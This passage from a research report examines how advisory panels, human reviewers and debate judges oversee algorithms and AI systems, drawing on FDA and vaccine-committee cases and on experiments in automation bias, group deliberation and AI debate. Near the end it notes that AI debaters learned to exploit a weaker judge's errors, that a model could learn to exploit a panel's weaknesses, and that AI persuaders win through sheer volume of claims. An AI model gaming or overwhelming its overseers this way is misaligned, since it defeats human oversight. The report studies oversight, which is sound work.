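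Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and the health department named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The official view of the committees had gone from outdated to indispensable in less than a year, and nothing prevents a third commissioner from changing it again.

Formal committees can also be heavily one-sided. On 23 July 2026 the FDA's committee on pharmacy compounding considered whether specialist pharmacies could dispense certain peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of more energy or faster healing. FDA staff advised against it. For BPC-157, proposed for ulcerative colitis, they found only one relevant trial, reported in a conference abstract, in which 46 people received the peptide as an enema. They found no human studies of another peptide, KPV.

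The committee backed both. Semuels (2026) reported in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* that the vote on BPC-157 was eight to six with one abstention, and that most of the yes votes came from members who represent or advise telehealth companies that could profit. By the end of the two-day meeting, the committee had narrowly backed six peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026). The FDA must still decide whether to follow the advice.

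Supporters on the committee made the serious argument that patients were already buying peptides of unknown quality on the grey market. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, also favoured wider access. The committee therefore voted with the agency's political leadership and against its scientists. Researchers who calculate an agreement rate treat the agency as a single party, so in a case like this the rate would depend on whose view they took to be the agency's.

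The meeting did follow the procedures that the expert panels lack. The FDA published its staff's analysis, and members voted by name, so reporters could connect the votes to the members' employers. These procedures made the result much easier to criticise, though they did not change it.

### Replacing the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, on which vaccines Americans should receive and when. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members and began to appoint replacements.

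Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. He also said that, without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. The second reason has some merit, because voters had elected a new government and it is not obvious that advisers chosen by the last one should keep their seats for most of its term. But if a government can replace every adviser at once, members know they may lose their seats for giving an unwelcome answer, and the panel fails the test of independence.

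The new members voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balance and picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the committee's votes (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). He also blocked the CDC's January decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines.

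The government appealed only the block on the appointees. Its lawyer told the appeals court on 6 October that the committee could not meet because Judge Murphy might block any new members too. Some of the appeals judges had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain what legal authority Murphy had for blocking the appointees. A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the block protected public health.

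By then ACIP had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The dispute was still unresolved on 10 November, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The medical groups had won in court but still had no working committee. A judge can undo a panel's votes fairly quickly, but restoring its former members and reputation is harder.

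### The EPA's ban on grant recipients

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees, with an exception for people from state, tribal and local governments. Pruitt said that members of three committees had received $77 million in EPA grants over three years, and that advisers should not depend financially on the agency they advise.

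A panel that reviews an agency's science needs independence from the agency as well as from industry. Zuckerman worries that researchers on the FDA's expert panels might hope that pleasing health officials would improve their chances of funding.

The ban was lopsided, though, because it removed university scientists with EPA grants but not employees of companies the EPA regulates. It also excluded people the agency had judged good enough to win competitive funding, much as strict conflict-of-interest rules at the FDA seem to have deprived its committees of expertise.

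In 2020, two federal courts ruled against the EPA's ban on grant recipients, which had by then shaped more than two years of appointments. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, the appeals court in Washington held that the agency had not properly explained its departure from federal ethics rules, which let grant recipients serve. A district court in New York struck down the policy, and the EPA did not appeal. Both courts faulted the agency's reasoning, so a future administration could try again with a better explanation.

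In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of two of the committees and invited them to reapply. Regan said this would restore scientific integrity, much as Pruitt had said the ban would secure independence. Both men may have been sincere, and both gained advisers more to their liking.

### Why agencies convene panels at all

An agency can often avoid calling its panel, and the obvious reason to call it anyway is to learn something. Zuckerman writes that the FDA schedules meetings when the evidence conflicts or when its staff disagree with one another or with outsiders.

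Another reason is reputation. In a 2010 article, the political scientist Susan Moffitt connected it to the FDA's use of public committees. Daval and colleagues note that the agency has cited favourable votes in public statements to support its decisions, such as its authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine for children. Unfavourable votes have the opposite effect. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, told Zuckerman and others that he disliked it when people criticised the FDA for approving a product its committee had opposed.

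The two motives lead to different choices about when to call a panel. Suppose an agency already intends to approve a drug, and an unfavourable vote would damage its reputation three times as much as a favourable vote would help. If p is the chance of a favourable vote, a meeting is worthwhile only if

p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 75%.

An agency that cares only about its reputation would hold meetings when it expects the panel to agree with it, while one that wants information would hold them when the answer is in doubt. Panels supported about 71% of new drugs from 2010 to 2021, so an agency concerned only with its reputation would not have called a panel on a typical new drug. The FDA probably has both motives, and the balance between them may have changed as meetings became rarer.

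Forrest and colleagues read the record as evidence for the reputational motive. They argue that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. The voting data cannot establish this motive, because an agency short of time would also rarely reconvene its panels. Lavertu and Weimer dealt with this problem better by modelling the choice to consult, but their data end in 2006.

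Sometimes it is Congress, rather than the agency, that wants the panel. Steven Balla and John Wright argued in 2001 that Congress uses advisory committees to keep control of agencies by ensuring that officials hear from the interest groups that mattered when it passed the law. They tested the idea on appointments to a council that advises the EPA on drinking water. On this view, the rule requiring balanced membership protects Congress's influence as well as the quality of the advice, and an agency that replaces a committee with a hand-picked panel escapes some of the supervision that Congress intended.

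### How much the cases can prove

These cases became public because they were controversial, so we cannot use them to estimate how often agencies misuse their control over panels. The FDA still acted in line with most of its panels' votes in the years when it convened fewer panels. To measure misuse, researchers would need a list of every decision that could have gone to a panel, including the uneventful ones, with the agency's reasons for convening one or not.

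The cases are better evidence that control over a panel can matter more than its members' expertise. The aducanumab panel had the expertise to see what was wrong with the trials, but the FDA approved the drug on grounds it had not put to the panel. ACIP provides something close to a before-and-after comparison, because the committee's role stayed the same while its recommendations changed after Kennedy replaced its members. But the new members differed from the old in both expertise and outlook, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

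The cases also do not show that the resulting decisions were wrong. An agency can choose its advisers cynically and still reach the right answer, as the FDA may have done on hormone therapy, but the public then has less reason to believe that answer.

Courts could intervene in the vaccine and EPA cases because federal law governs how US agencies treat their advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to a panel that an AI company sets up for itself. Unless the company has bound itself by contract or charter, it can call the panel when it likes, write its questions and dismiss its members, and nobody outside the company would have grounds to sue.

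## Experiments on people and groups checking algorithmic decisions

A panel with well-chosen members and a fair question must still be able to tell a good system from a bad one. The closest experimental evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a person sees one case and an algorithm's recommendation, then decides whether to follow it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often people catch the algorithm's errors and how often people wrongly overrule it.

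### What oversight policies assume

Many laws rely on people being good at checking algorithmic decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's main data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The policies in this last group usually call for an overseer who can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

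Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London judged three times as many live facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled risk scores, frequently to detain defendants whose scores supported release. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

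Part of the problem is how agencies choose the overseer. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one.

Green also argues that oversight policies create a false sense of security. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, on the condition that they used their own discretion. Green responds that if the court would not have trusted the score without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for trusting it with that oversight. Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the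 system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

The evidence in the review predates today's chatbots and agents, and even then the findings were mixed. In two linked experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no automation bias, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the second experiment, they did find a selective bias, with participants more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, the source made no significant difference. An overseer with this bias would catch some errors but let through those that match a prejudice, which are often the errors oversight is supposed to stop.

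### When checking makes decisions worse

Some arithmetic shows why a careful reviewer can still do harm. Suppose an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a. A reviewer overrules a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its correct ones. The share of correct final decisions is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the algorithm is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one. If it is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be 19 times as likely to do so. The better the algorithm, the more discerning its reviewer has to be.

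*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

One of the pooled experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. People who had the AI's advice scored 69%, so overruling it lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. Across all the experiments, the combination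 did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This is discouraging for the oversight of advanced systems, because overseers help least on the tasks where the system is better than they are. Newer evidence shows much the same thing. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, read and combine experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, which makes different tasks comparable.

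| Performance of people with AI | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of −0.35 means that a randomly chosen result from people with AI would beat one from the better of the two working alone about 40% of the time, if both kinds of result follow a bell curve. The estimate comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether people who did better with AI than alone caught its mistakes or just copied its good answers. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain.

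These averages are also a limited guide to safety because they measure overall performance. A reviewer who prevents one disaster but adds several trivial errors would look like a failure, and one who improves the average may still miss a disaster.

Some recent results are better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed requests for court rulings against parties who had not responded to a claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they generally outperformed both unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone. They gained more from accepting its correct advice than they lost from accepting its wrong advice. The assistant made a separate recommendation on each legal requirement, which may have made its errors easier to find than if it had made a single recommendation on the whole case.

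### Whether explanations help people find errors

Explanations, which policymakers often hope will solve the problem, improve oversight if they make people more likely to overrule wrong answers without making them much more likely to overrule correct ones. If explanations only make the algorithm more persuasive, people will overrule fewer answers, whether correct or wrong.

Several experiments that Green reviewed found the second effect. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations could lead people to trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. In Lai and Tan (2019), trust rose even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that making a model transparent left people less able to detect and correct its errors.

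Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) tested factual and counterfactual explanations of an algorithm's predictions of reoffending. The counterfactual explanations described how a case would have to differ for the prediction to change. The explanations separately improved people's assessments of the model's accuracy, its fairness and how well its stated confidence matched its results, but they did not improve the combined accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's own predictions. Someone may learn that a model is often wrong and still not know whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

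In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 update found that people gained more from generative AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002). This comparison was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too. It also measured gains over people working alone, which would rise if explanations merely persuaded people to accept more of a strong system's advice. The result is therefore some evidence that explanations are useful, but little evidence that they help people find errors.

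A sponsor can easily give a panel explanations of a model's behavior. A clear explanation of why the model refused a dangerous request may reassure the members without helping them find dangerous requests it would answer.

### Groups followed wrong advice more often

The experiments described so far tested individuals, but panels deliberate. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people, all recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read short profiles of real defendants, saw COMPAS's prediction and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They practised on eight cases with feedback, then judged six more for a bonus of $0.40 per correct answer. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

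| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Overruled it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Deliberation increased reliance on wrong advice by 15 percentage points. Groups also followed more of the correct advice, and the small difference in accuracy could easily have arisen by chance.

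Discussion appears to have made people agree with the algorithm more readily without changing how well they recognised its errors. Individuals overruled 47% of its wrong predictions and 37% of its correct ones, a gap of ten points. Groups overruled 32% and 24%, a gap of eight. Groups were right slightly more often than individuals because the algorithm was right more often than wrong, in about 57% of the pool of cases. If it had been right only 40% of the time and everyone had overruled it at the same rates, groups would have been right about 50% of the time and individuals about 53%.

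In the chat logs, some groups opened by stating the algorithm's prediction, and others cited it to support a view that a member already held. When members could not agree, they sometimes deferred to the algorithm. One participant wrote, "[S]ince we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." A recommendation that everyone sees before the discussion makes members' errors less independent, much as a shared briefing does.

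Groups had to agree, which probably made a tiebreaker more attractive. An FDA committee can finish with a split vote, such as 8 to 6, so its members have less need for one. The participants were also strangers with little at stake, and 22 of the 93 individuals had been assigned to groups that failed to form. The experiment is better evidence that deliberation does not automatically protect against bad advice than of how large the effect would be among experts.

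Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected a wrong prediction. That confidence could help panel members stand by an unpopular conclusion.

Chiang and colleagues found that groups with more varied members relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate. They measured this variation by comparing how much each member's predictions on an earlier set of cases depended on the defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge.

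### An artificial devil's advocate

If groups agree too readily, one member could be told to disagree. People who play devil's advocate often argue unconvincingly because they do not believe what they are saying, and some worry about how the rest of the group will treat them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this role to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

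The researchers deliberately trained a flawed algorithm to predict reoffending. They removed Black defendants with few previous crimes from its training data, so it was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for such defendants. Participants made their own predictions before seeing the algorithm's, then discussed the case and decided by majority vote. The chatbot argued against either the algorithm or the majority view. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

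Only the chatbot that argued against the algorithm throughout the discussion significantly improved groups' ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. The chatbot that argued against the majority had no significant effect. This makes sense if the risk comes from the recommendation, since a majority that has rejected wrong advice does not need to be persuaded to change its mind.

However, the improvement came mainly on cases that resembled the algorithm's training data, so the chatbot helped least with unfamiliar defendants, for whom the algorithm was least reliable. An AI panel would want the most help with unfamiliar uses, because a sponsor has usually tested the familiar ones already.

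Participants did not enjoy the process. Those who debated the most effective chatbot performed best but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. If a convening body judged its panel's procedures by asking members how the meeting went, it could drop the procedure that helped most.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, studied child protection workers who used an algorithm in group decisions. Observers thought that team members encouraged one another to keep using the tool and benefiting from it. Teams made every decision, so the study could not compare teams with individuals, but team size varied from day to day. Larger teams showed no detectable gain in efficiency but a greater gain in equity. Together with the smaller racial gap in the reoffending experiment, this suggests that groups may be more useful for making decisions fairer than for catching errors.

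### Why child-welfare screeners caught errors

The strongest evidence against Green's conclusion comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the predicted risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

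For some time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often because database queries wrongly returned zero. The county disclosed the fault, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. The study covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice.

Workers took the tool into account. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the high-risk label, up from 58% before the tool arrived. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all reports given the label, and 57% of those given it by mistake.

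The workers were better at noticing when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations largely supported their decisions. In that range, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. When a report should have been labeled high-risk, workers were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was.

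The workers had information, time and experience that the laboratory participants lacked. They had heard or read the caller's allegation, and they could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information when the tool had replaced it with a zero. Participants in the reoffending experiments had only a profile of eight facts, so they had little independent evidence that a particular prediction was wrong. The workers also had time to look into a case, and they had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would have done as well.

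The tool's lack of explanations may even have helped, because it displayed only a number and anyone who wanted to know more had to consult the original records. If it had also summarized its inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped consulting the records.

This was not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most. The error was also relatively easy to catch. Most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones, and when they weren't, the correct information was in a database the workers could open. If a model had learned a false pattern from accurate data, workers would find no such discrepancy. Even so, the workers investigated more than half of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled high-risk, though some may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

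### From single cases to whole systems

The people in these studies judged one case at a time, often in minutes. Green's review covers only this kind of oversight and excludes public task forces and people's councils, so his conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms does not extend to advisory panels.

Checking single cases can also be a poor way to learn about a system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as working out where the AI was strong or weak and using that to find undeserved points. These were impressions from workshops, and participants may not have found more errors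 this way. Still, the approach they preferred is closer to what a panel does.

Aggregate data can reveal faults that no single case would. In the devil's advocate experiment, a group that judged six Black defendants with few previous crimes would probably not have noticed the algorithm's weakness, because even an algorithm with 66% accuracy gets three or fewer out of six right about a third of the time. In a table of 200 such defendants, the shortfall would be obvious. In Allegheny County, workers corrected individual scores, but comparing thousands of displayed scores with recalculated ones revealed the extent of the fault.

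But somebody has to produce the table and decide to break the results down by race and criminal record. A panel that depends on its briefing file is closer to the laboratory participants, who had eight facts, than to the hotline workers, who could open the county's database themselves. If the file also contains a recommendation, members who disagree with each other may use it as a tiebreaker, as the groups in the chatroom did with COMPAS.

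A panel also rarely learns whether it was right. Participants in the reoffending experiment received feedback on eight practice cases, and hotline workers might hear what an investigation found. A panel that approves a general-purpose AI model may wait years for comparable feedback.

The group experiments described here show how a group treats an algorithm's advice about a defendant, but they did not test whether the group would notice that the algorithm was unfit for use. An experiment closer to a panel's work would give groups a file on a whole system, with a serious flaw visible in only one part of the data, and count how many groups found it. Some groups could receive only the developer's summary, and others the underlying results as well. Researchers could also vary whether the file ended with a recommendation.

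## Experiments on judging systems that know more than the judge

When an FDA committee meets, its members usually hear the sponsor's case and then the agency staff's analysis of the same data. Both know the data better than the members do. AI safety researchers study a simpler version of this because they expect people will have to judge AI systems that know more than their judges. In these experiments, two advocates argue for opposite answers, and a judge who lacks their information decides which is right.

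### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two equally capable systems argue, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that a false claim would lose because the opponent could expose it. This works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate mainly with human debaters as stand-ins for more capable AI.

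1. The researchers chose a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and a hard question about it, with one right and one wrong answer.
2. Two debaters read the story, and each had to defend one of the answers. The judge never saw the story.
3. The judge stated how likely each answer seemed. Because the stories were fiction, most judges started close to 50%.
4. The debaters wrote opening statements of up to 750 characters, without seeing each other's. They could quote up to 250 characters of the story, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them.
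5. The judge asked questions and revised the probabilities, and the debaters replied in turn.
6. The judge ended the debate when another round no longer seemed worth a small penalty.

Other judges heard from a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. This arrangement, which researchers call consultancy, resembles a panel that hears only from the sponsor.

Judges scored log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p was the final probability they gave the right answer and t was the number of extra rounds they asked for. This rule heavily penalized misplaced certainty. A judge who answered 50% without asking for extra rounds would score −1. After three extra rounds, a judge who was 80% sure of the right answer would score about −0.5, and one who was 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.5.

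### What the early experiments found

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, but its debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. It also measured how often human judges were right without help.

| Share of correct verdicts by human judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
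|---|---|---|---|
| Human advocates (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 advocates (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo advocates (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate beat a single adviser by ten points in two of the three comparisons. It made no difference when GPT-4 was the advocate, apparently because GPT-4 was poor at both debating and advising. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as the human advocates and often repeated its quotations.

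Khan and colleagues made their advocates more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. More persuasive single advisers led AI judges to make more mistakes, but more persuasive debaters led them to make fewer. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with people. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. If this holds for panels, a sponsor's excellent presenters make a one-sided hearing less reliable, but such presenters may make a two-sided hearing more reliable.

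Judges who heard one human adviser scored −1.24 on average, worse than if they had answered 50% and left. Judges in human debates averaged −0.89. They were still overconfident, since they were right 88% of the time when they said they were at least 95% certain.

Mistakes in consultancies and debates also had different causes. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Models of strategic disclosure predict this problem for an overseer who doesn't know what to ask for. In debates, an opponent could produce that evidence, but 46% of the wrong verdicts involved an honest debater who left out something important. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after a change of mind, before anyone could answer the new reasoning. The debate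 figures are based on only about two dozen wrong verdicts.

### When debate adds little

Much of the benefit in both experiments seems to come from the debaters being able to quote from a text that the judges did not have. Two studies led by Alicia Parrish in 2022 gave judges short debates about similar questions, without full access to the text, but accuracy did not improve. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when AI debaters had no information that the AI judge lacked, debate was not consistently more accurate than asking the judge directly. Debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

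For a newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They tested 507 people on them, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of no more than 100 words.

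Judges who read a debate improved from 41% correct to 58%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The debate group's gain is less impressive because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, it had 92 members, and guessing would match or beat their final accuracy about 9% of the time. But another group that read debates and then discussed them improved from 52% to 63%, and the two groups together did clearly better than chance. Debate probably helped these judges, though they were still wrong about four times in ten.

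That accuracy is far below the 88% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. One likely reason is that Carro's judges had only two fluent accounts of the facts and no verified quotations to test them against. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of quotations.

Debate helped AI judges much less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and that several of the AI judges already knew most of the answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), obtained better results for AI judges on disputed claims about COVID-19. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o did about as well, and models that imitated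 particular human viewpoints did better than either.

The ability gap between judge and debaters may limit how well debate works in the long run. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025). Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. A panel may therefore oversee this year's models successfully but fail with their successors, even if it follows the same procedure.

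Most of these experiments also made the two answers equally likely to be right, whereas a panel is more likely to face a sponsor that has usually been correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which covers two studies of human judges, reports that it was difficult to give useful help to people who had seen an AI system's output and knew that the system was usually but not always right. Automation bias does its damage in this setting, which balanced debate experiments exclude by design.

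An FDA hearing differs from the experiments in other ways. Agency staff can study only what the sponsor has submitted or published, so the two advocates are not equally informed. Nobody assigns either of them to argue for the right answer, and both may miss the same flaw. There may also be no short passage that settles the question. Michael and colleagues accept that on harder questions both debaters might do best by making arguments too complicated for the judge to follow.

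Still, the aducanumab meeting fits the experimental results fairly well. Most of the jointly written briefing file was close to the work of a single adviser, but an FDA statistician dissented in it and had the trial data to support the criticism, and the panel largely agreed with the statistician. One informed opponent may be enough if that person has access to the evidence and can show it to the panel.

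### Several judges and one debate

Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining the verdicts of several judges, as a panel would. When judges voted separately after a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Both figures are close to the figure of about 66% that Condorcet's theorem predicts for three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time.

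Discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They did so after the debate, so members had already heard the arguments on both sides and may have had little to add. In their discussions, members of an FDA panel can draw on clinical experience that is not in the file, which this experiment could not capture.

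Giving confident judges more weight makes sense only if confidence goes with accuracy, as it did here. Judges who had read debates were right in about 61% of their verdicts, and in 75% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But they were that confident in only about 28% of verdicts. A panel that counted only these high-confidence verdicts would be more accurate, but it would often have no verdict to use.

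An experiment with AI judges suggests that pressure to conform can make a panel less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave copies of one model different starting beliefs, showed them a debate and let them deliberate in threes. When the copies had to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When they did not have to agree, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, though with three judges the difference could have been chance. Human panel members are more independent than copies of one model, but those who share training and a briefing are not fully independent.

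### Persuasion without an opponent

Debate is useful only if true arguments have some advantage over false ones. A large persuasion experiment gives reason to doubt that they do when nobody argues back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of about 14 minutes. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

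The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time for research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by 21p.

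The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their feeling that a partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

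The study did not measure whether people reached the truth, because the stances were political opinions with no correct answer. Each participant heard only one persuader, as in consultancy, so the results do not show that debate fails. Participants were taking a paid online survey and did not know the persuader. When the researchers surveyed them again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a panel usually votes the same day, so even a short-lived effect would last long enough to influence the vote.

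*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested the role of truth more directly, using claims that were either true or false. When people were unsure of an answer, AI models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the correct answer. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. Confidence was an unreliable defence, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Panel members assessing an unfamiliar kind of AI system would mostly be unsure of the answers.

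These findings are consistent with the better results for debate. In the debate experiments, someone always argued the other side, and judges typically read about 1,000 words or fewer, so neither side could gain an advantage through volume. A sponsor that used an AI model to write its submission could produce claims faster than agency staff could check them, much as the regulated companies Wagner describes overload an agency with comments. Even if someone were assigned to argue the other side, they would not have time to answer.

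Carro and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which AI debaters trained against a weaker AI judge. The judge's accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit its errors. A model could likewise learn to exploit a human panel's predictable weaknesses if a company trained it on records of what had satisfied earlier panels.

### How well experts judge AI safety research

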